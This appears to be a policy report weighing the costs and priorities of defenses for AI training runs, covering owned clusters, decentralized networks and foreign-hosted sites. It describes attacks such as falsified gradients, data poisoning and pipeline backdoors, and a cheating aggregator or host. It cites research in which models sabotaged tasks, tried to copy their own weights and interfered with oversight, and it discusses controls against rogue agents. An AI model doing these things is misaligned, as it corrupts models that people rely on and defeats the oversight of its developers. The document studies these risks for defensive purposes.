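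Take an illustrative run that costs $1 billion. A defense that slows training by 5% costs about $50 million. If a successful attack would cost $10 billion, the defense has to cut its probability by 0.5 percentage points, for instance from 0.8% to 0.3%. At an overhead of 0.86%, the figure ByteDance measured for its fault detector, the cost is $8.6 million and the threshold is 0.086 points. (That detector doesn't stop an attacker who controls the machine, so the figure serves only as an example of a small overhead.)

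| Overhead | Cost | Cut needed if the loss is $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | 0.1 points | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.86% | $8.6 million | 0.86 | 0.086 | 0.0086 |
| 5% | $50 million | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100% (running everything twice) | $1 billion | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The earlier comparison with theft used invented figures of 10% for the chance that an attacker subverts a node and 1% for the chance that corruption then succeeds, or 0.1% overall. With a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss, even a perfect gradient defense would be worth at most $10 million, or 1% of the cost of the run.

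Nobody has good data on these probabilities, so it may be easier to use the rule backward. To justify the 5% defense, a developer has to believe it would prevent a successful attack on at least one run in 200. For the 0.86% defense, the threshold is about one run in 1,160.

### What a run costs

A billion dollars is on the high side for a training run in 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run as

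cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training actually uses. They assume 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at peak, 15 to 35% utilization for the main stage of training, and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ operations take 112 million GPU-hours and cost about $225 million. Across the full ranges for these assumptions, the cost is $120 million to $560 million. The true cost may be higher because the operation count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), and Denain and Wu assume lower utilization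 for that stage. A reply to that post considers three times as many operations for Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0, which would cost $360 million to $1.7 billion.

Other estimates are similar. Poleg's *Old/New* charts data from the research group Epoch AI that put the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic could afford such a run. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $1 billion is about nine days of that spending.

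A cheaper run makes defenses easier to justify. If the run costs $225 million and the loss is still $10 billion, the 5% defense has to reduce the risk by only 0.11 percentage points to justify its cost. A model's value depends on what it can do, so as better algorithms reduce the cost of training, a defense that slows training by a fixed percentage costs less relative to the value of the model it protects.

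That holds only if the developer limits the slowdown to the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, including roughly $500 million for the final runs of released models. Applying the defense to every experiment would have cost about ten times as much as applying it only to those final runs.

### What delay adds

A developer that keeps its release date must accept a slightly less trained model. If it extends the run instead, it pays for extra computing and releases the model later. A 5% loss of speed adds 4.7 days to a 90-day run.

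The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic, or about $185 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise this by 10%, and half of the increase is profit. Each day of delay then costs $9.2 million, and 4.7 days cost about $44 million. With the delay included, the 5% defense costs $94 million in total and has to remove 0.94 points of risk to break even, instead of 0.5. A 0.86% defense costs about $16 million in total and has to remove 0.16 points.

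For the $225 million run, delay would cost four times as much as the extra computing. This could overstate the loss, since some customers would buy a little later. But the figures also go out of date quickly. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August.

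A defense that runs on separate machines, such as a replay pool, mostly avoids this slowdown. A developer in a close race might reasonably pay $20 million for a pool rather than accept a slowdown that costs $10 million in computing.

False alarms cause delay too. Halting a $1 billion, 90-day run for one day wastes about $11 million of computing, more than the 0.86% defense adds to the cost of the whole run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. It is best to decide before the run which alarms justify a halt. If training is exactly repeatable, operators can often check a suspicious step by rerunning it on the replay pool while training continues.

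### How large the loss might be

The $10 billion loss in the example is about 0.7% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought in its stock offering (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). That loss is plausible for a leading developer whose corrupted model reaches customers, but too high if the developer finds the corruption before then.

If the developer discovers the problem at the end of the run and has to repeat the last 45 days, it loses $500 million of computing and, on the assumptions above, $415 million through delay. To justify its cost against this loss of about $0.9 billion, the 5% defense would have to lower the risk of that loss by more than five percentage points. At best, replay reduces a $10 billion loss to the cost of repeating part of the run, because it doesn't prevent the attack itself.

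Theft can't be undone, and a thief may gain more than the cost of the final run. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works can skip much of the experimentation, which is where most of the money goes.

These figures count only the developer's own loss. Someone judging the decision on behalf of the public should also count the harm to everyone else who relies on the model. If that raises the loss to $100 billion, the 5% defense needs to remove only 0.05 percentage points of risk, so a regulator could reasonably demand a defense that the developer was commercially right to reject.

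### Why shared defenses come first

Access control, signed code, attestation and logging make it harder to take over a machine or go unnoticed afterwards. They lower the risk of theft, tampering and false gradients, while a robust averaging rule addresses only false gradients. The invented figures below illustrate the size of this difference, assuming any successful attack would cost $10 billion.

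| Chance of a successful attack | No new defenses | Shared defenses | Shared defenses and 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Altered code or swapped checkpoint | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned data | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| False gradients from one node | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Expected loss | $660 million | $162 million | $150 million |

The shared defenses save $498 million, nearly 17 times their price if they cost $30 million. Only $8 million of the savings comes from preventing false gradients. After the developer has bought these defenses, false gradients account for $2 million of the expected loss, so a defense that deals only with gradients is worth at most $2 million.

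Replay does better than a robust rule here because it also catches some altered code. It saves about $12 million in total. A 1% pool costs $10 million, or up to $19 million if the developer also has to start storing the state before every step. Replay therefore saves slightly more than it costs for a developer that already stores those states and has repeatable training, but costs more than it saves for one that has neither.

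Even if replay passes the break-even test, another defense may be a better purchase. Theft still accounts for $100 million of the expected loss. If spending another $10 million on security against theft would halve that, it would save $50 million, four times as much as replay. A developer with enough money and staff should buy both. If its budget or its security engineers' time is limited, it should rank its options by loss avoided per dollar or per engineer-month.

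Some shared defenses slow training only slightly but are easy to overlook. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of single-owner training clusters and found that the standards were not designed for such clusters. One gap is the management network, which staff use to restart servers and update their firmware. An intruder there could spread across the cluster, and estimates based on one subverted node would then be far too low. The think tank recommends giving this network the strictest protection.

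It also recommends strong integrity and access controls for checkpoint storage, which hinder both theft and swaps.

### Signed code and protected links

In the level 5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want every AI chip in a weight enclave to check a cryptographic signature on all code before running it, including the small programs for individual operations such as multiplying two matrices. This one control would prevent an intruder who controls the host computer from loading a new program onto the chip, whether to copy weights or to change gradients.

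The intruder might still misuse approved programs. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host could string harmless operations together to leak data. They suggest having the chip's firmware accept operations only in an approved order, or combining many operations into larger programs that reviewers have checked for leaks. The intruder could also corrupt a gradient by making one extra call to an approved addition program, which would change the total. An order check should catch the extra call. For combined programs, reviewers would also need to check that the result is correct.

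The rules for links between chips also serve both purposes. The chips must prove their identities to one another without relying on their hosts, then encrypt everything they exchange in a way that reveals changes. Each chip blocks the host from the relevant memory before decrypting incoming data, and encrypts any output before restoring the host's access. A compromised host therefore can't read the weights or alter a gradient on its way to another machine. It might still supply the wrong documents, so the developer also needs the independent record of assignments.

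Strict signing would frustrate researchers who routinely modify their software, as those at ByteDance did. Thiergart and colleagues therefore apply it fully only inside the enclaves. Elsewhere on the isolated network, people and AI models can run experimental code in confined environments without a full human review. Commands that involve the protected models need approval from two people, and for operations on the weights, at least one of them must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The developer must also keep checking attestations and store the results in a log that reveals tampering.

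Current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor, and vendors don't promise protection against physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a developer that may want them in 2029 has to ask for them now. Other shared defenses, such as two-person approval and signature checks in ordinary software, don't depend on new chips.

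Standards bodies are working on these problems. The program of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists talks on the level 5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3, and a security framework for AI data centers.

### Testing the case for a low priority

The case for buying gradient-only defenses last depends on conditions that don't always hold: other attacks are easier and gain the attacker more, averaging reduces what one node can do, and the developer can repair the damage.

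An attacker who wants the model gains more by stealing it than by sabotaging its training, but one who already has an equally good model may prefer quiet sabotage. Even then, altering the shared training code is easier than falsifying gradients, and shared defenses protect against such changes to the code. Gradual sabotage also requires many corrupted steps, and random replay is good at catching these, so a developer worried mainly about slow sabotage should choose replay over a robust rule.

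Some states may want to stop a rival's run. Thiergart and colleagues say that states have strong incentives to acquire models capable of automating AI research, or to prevent rivals from acquiring them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

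This is a good reason to take sabotage seriously, but it only partly supports gradient defenses. A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, and a state that doesn't mind being noticed can cut the power or crash the machines. Backups and physical security help against such attacks, but checking gradients doesn't. The harder case is a state that wants the damage to look like bad luck. If this possibility raised the chance of successful gradient corruption tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%, preventing it would be worth up to $20 million in the example. That would pay for a 1% replay pool but not for a 5% slowdown.

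Stealing weights may no longer be the easier attack once a developer adopts enclaves and bandwidth caps. But these measures don't protect against poisoned public text, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. An attacker who wants a backdoor will probably still find it easier to poison data, even after the developer has secured its weights.

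Averaging helps little when it combines few copies of a layer, or when an attacker controls much of the cluster. AI agents could soon have that much control. The NIST workshop included a talk on letting agents manage computing, cooling and energy in AI data centers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, and how well people can oversee agents' actions on the company's own systems.

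*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that misaligned models can pose the same risks as human insiders, because they have authorized access and could use it to do harm, deliberately or by mistake. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights, sought access to forbidden tools and interfered with oversight. The memo is about AI in government, and it cautions that behavior in adversarial tests doesn't show how models will behave in normal use. A training cluster is still a sensitive place to run them, because the agents there may be helping to build their successors. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

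Robust averaging is poorly suited to this threat because an agent with permission to change training code or data doesn't need to falsify one worker's gradients. The better defense is to restrict that permission. Agents could propose changes, but people would hold the signing keys, and the agents would be unable to edit the logs. AI reviewers aren't a full substitute for human ones, since attackers can write code designed to fool them.

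Replay can help against a rogue agent if the agent can't interfere with the pool. Separate passwords aren't enough if copies of the same model run both systems, because the copies may share a flaw. People or a different model should administer the pool. Pistillo and colleagues also recommend testing models in the specific setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still hold if a model evades both. For a cluster, the developer could give an agent a chance to tamper with a small mock run, then check whether any tampering shows up in the logs and the replay.

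The level 5 draft treats misaligned models as a kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defenses against states to work against these models too, but have left specific measures for later versions.

A developer can repair a corrupted model only after finding the problem. If a hidden flaw costs $200 million a month, the loss reaches $1 billion after five months and $10 billion after 50. Losses that grow until the flaw is found make every integrity defense more valuable. But poisoned data and swapped checkpoints can also go undetected, and they are more likely than gradient tampering, so most of the extra money should still go to preventing them.

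False gradients leave almost no trace, but the developer can make a later investigation possible by keeping hashes of every step, the list of documents, a copy of the software and one full checkpoint per day. Investigators could then replay any suspicious day if training was repeatable and they still had the right type of GPU. For a trillion-weight model, 90 daily checkpoints take up about 1,080 terabytes, far less than the state at every step would.

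### An order of purchase

The table starts with measures that nearly every developer should have and ends with one that hardly any can justify. Costs are for the illustrative $1 billion run and exclude delay.

| Purchase | Cost | Cut in risk needed against a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms, signed checkpoints, records of documents and software | Staff time, almost no training speed | Close to zero |
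| Access limits, two-person approval, signed code, attestation, a protected management network | $30 million (invented) | 0.3 points across all routes |
| Fault detection with repeatable training | $8.6 million at ByteDance's overhead, plus any cost of repeatability | 0.086 points or more, unless savings from catching faulty chips cover it |
| Replaying 0.1% of steps | $1–10 million | 0.01–0.1 points |
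| Replaying 1% of steps | $10–19 million | 0.1–0.19 points |
| A robust averaging rule | $50 million if it costs 5% | 0.5 points |
| Running everything twice | $1 billion | 10 points |

Fault detection comes before replay because faulty chips are a known problem. Fault detection requires repeatable training, which also makes exact replay possible. The ranges for replay reflect the overhead of saving the state before every step, which is the same whether the pool checks 0.1% of steps or 1%. A developer that has to accept this overhead anyway gets much more protection from the larger pool.

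The smaller pool is close to the practical minimum. At $2 per GPU-hour, a $1 billion run over 90 days uses about 231,000 GPUs, so a pool of 0.1% has about 231. Replaying a step of a trillion-weight model takes about 200 GPUs.

The 5% for robust averaging is a placeholder, because nobody has measured it at this scale. A simple limit on each worker's gradient might add much less overhead, and it could move ahead of replay if it does no harm in tests on a smaller model.

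Several developments should move a developer further down the table:

- It has made theft so difficult that a capable attacker would do better to corrupt the model.
- Its models are close to automating AI research, which gives rival states more reason to interfere and raises the loss if they succeed.
- Machines produce errors that disappear after a restart, and engineers can't trace them to faulty hardware or ordinary bugs.
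- AI agents gain the power to change training code, data or machine settings without a person's approval.
- A new layout leaves only a few copies of each layer, so one bad machine has more influence on the average.
- Better software reduces the cost of a defense. If repeatable training becomes free, for example, replay may pay even though the threat hasn't changed.
- Investigators confirm that someone has corrupted gradients in a real training run, which would be the first direct evidence for a probability that developers now have to guess.

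## Training shared among parties that do not trust one another

The order in which a developer should buy defenses for its own cluster depends on the model being secret and on one owner being able to vet every machine. Both conditions may fail when several parties train a model together. If each party receives the weights as part of the work, no participant needs to steal them. But every participant relies on gradients that strangers or rivals computed on machines it can't inspect, so gradient integrity can move from near the bottom of the list of priorities to the top.

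In the earlier example, an attacker had a 10% chance of subverting a node and then a 1% chance of corrupting the model, or 0.1% overall. In a network open to anyone, the attacker can join instead of subverting a node, which raises the overall chance to 1%. Averaging also dilutes a bad contribution less when there are few contributors. In Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight training run by Lidin and colleagues, an average of 16.9 participants contributed to each update, so each supplied about 6% of it.

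Theft by outsiders can still matter if the group wants to keep the model to itself, because an outsider can steal it from whichever member protects its copy least carefully.

### Strangers, partners and states

Open networks accept volunteers or paid strangers. In the Covenant-72B run, every participant held the full model, which the organizers later published. The organizers chose the training data and assigned parts of it to participants, whom they knew only by identifiers on a blockchain. Those identifiers can be transferred, so a participant who cheated had little to lose beyond their pay and their place in the run.

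Some open networks split the model instead. *Agora* describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that Pluralis Research trained with 330 contributed machines, each holding one of seven pipeline stages. The aim is to keep the model's value with the people who trained it, so theft by participants becomes a concern again. Contributors could not join the first or last stage, so none could collect the whole model by running several machines. Pluralis ran machines in every stage, so it could have assembled the whole model. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), the company works toward a design that would stop participants from extracting usable weights.

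Members of a consortium know one another, so one that cheats may be sued or lose its reputation. All members usually get the model, and some consortia also release it to the public. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM released the weights, checkpoints and logs of a 9-billion-parameter model in December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). The consortium also released the data for the main training phase. Other groups work together because their members can't share their data, so each member chooses its own documents and the others never see them.

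In a joint project between states, each government might hold a copy of the weights, or they might keep the only copy at a site they guard together. They would have to negotiate over the data. A state that cheated could lose access or face retaliation, but probably no court could force it to pay. Sharing computers is a smaller step because it doesn't require rival governments to rely on one another's gradients. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion weights on shared European machines.

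### How large open runs have become

Multiplying six operations by the number of weights and tokens gives a rough estimate of the computation in each run.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
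| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone who passed the admission checks |

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used about one-thousandth of the computation of frontier runs. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, still used only about 1/210 of 10²⁶ operations, the upper limit that Anthropic's chief science officer gave for most of the company's 2026 models. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compared it to a model that users would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024.

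The compute used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. At those rates, internet training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that open networks can gather enough chips to sustain that growth.

Training a larger model does not necessarily take more computation. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, a promotional article, calls the training of Orion, a 100-billion-weight model, the largest announced decentralized run. The run used 48 A100 GPUs, which would need about a year at peak speed to match Covenant-72B's computation. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans for a model ten times the size of Orion.

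A training run can also be open to inspection without letting strangers contribute computation. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a project that publishes its code and logs during training but runs on computing power from a single donor, so the organizers don't have to defend against malicious contributors. They planned to train on 18 trillion tokens, with 23 billion weights active for each, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as for Covenant-72B.

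### From approved lists to scores

One early volunteer run took 22 days to finish a job that would have taken a server with eight V100 GPUs over three months. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models*, the organizers admitted only approved participants and assumed that all their gradients were correct.

The protocol that Gorbunov and colleagues presented in 2022 removed that assumption without adding a trusted machine by having the workers check one another. This was practical for the small language model in their test because any worker could easily repeat another's calculation. In Covenant-72B, each participant trained alone on at least eight B200 GPUs for 20 minutes between updates, so repeating one participant's work would have occupied a second set of those GPUs for just as long.

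Lidin and colleagues instead tested how updates affected the model. A validator, the machine that scores contributions, measured the loss on a small batch of text before and after applying an update. It tested only some participants in each round and kept a running ranking of all of them. It also gave a negative score to any participant whose update improved the model more on other documents than on the ones assigned to that participant, since the participant had probably copied someone else's work or trained on the wrong data.

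The validator chose at most 20 updates per round. All participants downloaded these and computed the new model themselves, so the validator couldn't secretly change the average. But they still had to trust its choice of updates.

These tests are good at catching laziness, copying and crude damage, but they will probably miss a backdoor because the test text is unlikely to contain the trigger.

Pluralis-8B relied heavily on checking machines before admitting them. An admission server could test a machine's memory and connection, verify that it ran an unmodified copy of the software, and require its owner to log in. Admitted machines received signed credentials that soon expired, so Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credentials. *Agora* acknowledges that the operator cannot directly confirm that an admitted machine is doing its work. The owner might also change the program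 after it passes the software check.

Workers in this run updated their own copies of the weights and never sent out weight gradients. Every 20 steps, Pluralis's machines averaged a twentieth of the weights across workers. Contributors did not compute any of the averages, so they could not falsify the result for everyone else. A contributor could still submit bad weights or pass false activations down the pipeline.

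### How SENTINEL watches a pipeline

Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis designed SENTINEL to catch false activations and gradients sent between stages. All traffic between stages goes through trusted machines called verifiers, which can use ordinary processors because they don't repeat the workers' calculations. In the team's example, a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour and a GPU worker $1.21.

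For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average m of the activations that workers send:

m_new = 0.9 × m_old + 0.1 × (average of the latest activations)

The verifier keeps a similar running average for the gradients passed between stages, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It then measures how far each worker's numbers are from the running average in four ways, including the typical size of the differences and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It flags a worker if any one of these measurements is suspicious.

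The thresholds adapt to recent distances. Suppose the middle half of these distances lies between 0.9 and 1.1, with a median of 1.0. That range is 0.2 wide, and the usual rule allows 1.5 times the width on either side of the median, so the verifier would accept distances between 0.7 and 1.3. SENTINEL adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

When a verifier flags a worker, it alerts the verifiers downstream so that they don't flag honest workers that received bad input. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the running average. A worker is removed after five violations or one extreme violation, but 100 consecutive steps without a violation cancel an earlier one.

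Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this on a 0.6-billion-weight model with 128 workers in 16 stages. Two of the eight workers in each stage were malicious, though only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. The F1 score in the table, which has a maximum of 100%, combines precision (the share of flagged workers who were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious workers caught).

| What the attackers sent | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without |
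|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | n/a | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations with added noise | 88% | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| Gradients disguised as normal variation | 88% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients with 1% of the signs flipped | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

SENTINEL did well against attacks that would have ruined the model. Without a defense, sending zeros raised the loss to about the level of random guessing, but SENTINEL banned the attackers after six or seven steps on average. It was much slower against the disguised gradients, taking about 211 steps to ban attackers and missing a fifth of them.

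The largest test used a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers. Precision was 94.9% and recall was 68.6%, for an F1 score of 79.6%. Nearly a third of the malicious workers went undetected, but the final loss was only 0.046 higher than without an attack. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, five of the eight workers flagged during one attack were honest.

Having a second worker repeat every calculation would catch all these attacks but halve the training speed. The team estimates that the same machines could process 12,966 tokens per second with SENTINEL or 6,483 with duplication. Random replay requires less computation, but the team rejected it because some attacks wreck a model within a few steps. That objection is weaker if the operator can return to an earlier checkpoint.

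### Whom the participants still have to trust

SENTINEL needs an initial period in which every machine is honest, to establish a baseline for normal activations. In the experiments, this took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the operator could begin with 40 machines of its own and then admit 280 from the public. The operator must therefore be able to train the model alone, if slowly. This arrangement suits a company inviting volunteers, but in a consortium the other members would have to accept a baseline set by one member's machines.

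The operator also has to run the first and last stages, because they handle the text and compute the loss. Pluralis-8B already worked this way. Rival states would need a neutral operator to run these stages and the verifiers, or some way to check the operator too.

SENTINEL also requires malicious workers to make up less than half of every stage. If an operator assigns workers to p stages at random, with d workers in each, the probability that every stage meets this condition is at least 1 − ε as long as the number of malicious workers is no more than

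p × (d/2 − √(d/2 × ln(p/ε)))

With 16 stages of 100 workers and ε set to 1%, the formula allows about 490 malicious workers out of 1,600. With eight workers per stage, as in the main experiments, it gives a negative number and so provides no guarantee. The risk in that layout can still be modest. If 13 of the 128 workers are malicious, the chance that they make up at least half of some stage is about 6%.

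Real networks may not assign workers at random. Pluralis-8B's admission server sent newcomers to stages that were short of machines, so attackers who joined at the same time could have ended up in the same stage. One person can also register many machines unless the operator checks identities.

The majority condition is hardest to meet in a project between two states that supply equal numbers of workers. If one cheats with all its machines, half of every stage is malicious, and neither SENTINEL nor a robust averaging rule can be relied on. The states could instead replay random samples of each other's steps, which doesn't require an honest majority. If five partners each replayed a different random 1% of the steps, together they would cover almost 5%. But partners would have to show one another the training documents and, for exact comparisons, agree on hardware and software.

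### Attacks too weak to notice

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks weak enough to escape SENTINEL do little harm. They prove that, under certain conditions, such attacks can shift the result of training by at most an amount proportional to the detection threshold. The proof assumes a fixed threshold, but the real system keeps changing it.

The harm in their experiments was sometimes larger than "little" suggests. Flipping 1% of the gradient signs raised the loss by 0.17, which made the test text about 19% less predictable to the model, and the defense gave no warning. A developer that pays for small gains in training speed would not want to lose that much quality.

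The SENTINEL experiments also included attackers who tracked the running average themselves and drifted toward a chosen target. SENTINEL caught them all. But without protection, this attack pushed the loss to about 7.8, so the test doesn't show whether SENTINEL would catch a much slower drift.

An attacker with a specific goal may not need to raise the loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), the attacker controlled one middle stage of a pipeline and had no access to the training data. Adding the trigger word to a prompt reduced the share of aligned answers from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training. SENTINEL's designers exclude backdoors and attacks on the averaging of weight gradients from its scope. They recommend adding a robust averaging rule to defend against attacks on averaging, and SENTINEL still worked when they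 combined it with one such rule, Krum.

### Honest gradients from poisoned data

A participant can follow every rule and still corrupt the model by training on poisoned documents. Recomputing the gradient won't reveal this, just as it won't reveal swapped documents on a developer's own cluster, and the activations may look normal enough to pass SENTINEL's checks.

Choosing the documents centrally helps only if someone checks that participants use them. In Covenant-72B, each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, and the run took roughly 5,500 rounds. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contained 420,000 tokens, so a participant who joined a tenth of the rounds could have inserted them all by replacing about one in 15,000 of its tokens. A change that small would probably not affect the comparison between assigned and other documents. The backdoor is less certain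 to work, because the model was more than five times as large as any that Souly's team tested, and the run compressed its updates heavily.

A consortium that trains on private data has no shared list of documents to check against. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied organizations that exchange adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model. One poisoned member could spread a backdoor to others that had never trained on a poisoned example. Their defense, CHORUS, lets each member screen its neighbors' adapters before combining them, without knowing the backdoor's trigger or sharing test data. It reduced the attack's success rate among the attacker's neighbors from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. This is the most encouraging result for this problem, but the backdoor only made models refuse requests,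 and adapters are far smaller than a full model.

The party that combines the contributions may also cheat. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that reconstructs fragments of the members' private text from their updates and uses them to make poisoned training examples. It then trains the finished model on those examples just before sending it back. Members could detect the extra training if each also computed the final average, as Covenant-72B's participants did. But if all members could see the individual updates, they could reconstruct private text in the same way.

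*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that later training stages add more suppliers, and that developers can't always fully verify the suppliers' data. In a consortium, one member might supply the example answers and another the ratings, so checking only one set could miss an attack on the other.

Rival states that train a model together may also disagree about what counts as poisoned data, because that depends on what the developer intended, and a joint model has several developers. One government may consider a news archive ordinary history while another considers it propaganda. No test of gradients or documents can settle that disagreement, so the partners would have to agree on a list of sources before training starts.

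## Training on machines that another company or state hosts

Parties that train a model together each control their own machines, whereas a developer that rents a cluster relies on machines in someone else's building. Developers commonly do this even within their own country. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* describes training GPT-5.5 on Oracle's cloud in Abilene, Texas. But Oracle answers to the same courts as OpenAI and would lose other customers if anyone caught it tampering. A host abroad may answer to a government that wants to obtain the model or wants it to fail.

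### When the host is the attacker

The host's staff already have physical access to the cluster, whereas an intruder has to gain access and may lose it. Staff can take weeks to swap a machine for an altered one, tap a cable or copy a drive. Their government can order them to help it and forbid them to tell the customer.

Robust aggregation fails here because it needs an honest majority of workers, and the host has access to every worker and to the machines that combine the gradients. Splitting the run equally between two hosts doesn't help, because each would still control half of the workers.

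Averaging no longer dilutes the attack either, because a host could falsify the average itself. It could also train a backdoored copy of the model on spare machines and substitute the copy's weights between two steps, which amounts to a mid-run checkpoint swap.

Replay still works if the developer runs it on machines the host can't reach. The bandwidth cap no longer prevents theft, because the host's staff can carry a drive out of the building.

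### Who runs the Gulf's AI clusters

The main case of foreign hosting is in Abu Dhabi. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes plans for a 5-gigawatt campus that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced in May 2025. The campus's centerpiece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI.

Several companies share control of the Stargate UAE cluster. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the UAE president's website, names the Emirati company G42 as the builder and OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national-security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. American companies would therefore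 run the machines day to day in a building owned by a company that a foreign security official controls.

The first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete by December 8, 2026 (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Epoch AI estimates that this phase will provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100 GPUs, and that the full gigawatt will provide about eight times as much, probably in early 2028. At 25% utilization, the first phase could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days, so it is large enough to train a frontier model.

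Public statements suggest that the UAE site will mainly serve finished models. The 2025 announcement on the president's website promises "low latency inferencing", which means answering users quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes reaching people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population, but doesn't rule out training there.

If the site only serves models, the host has no gradients to corrupt, but its building will contain complete copies of the weights. In reinforcement learning, a site built for serving can also contribute to training, because generating a model's attempts at tasks is much the same work as answering users. A developer could generate the attempts in Abu Dhabi and compute the gradients in Texas. A hostile host could then poison the training by editing the attempts, even though every gradient would be correct for the data it came from.

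Saudi Arabia's projects are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. Hancock reports that Humain and Nvidia announced plans in October 2026 for about 27,000 GPUs, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027.

### What the export rules require

American export controls are the main outside check on these hosts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced in November 2025 that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement gave few details, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making the requirements public.

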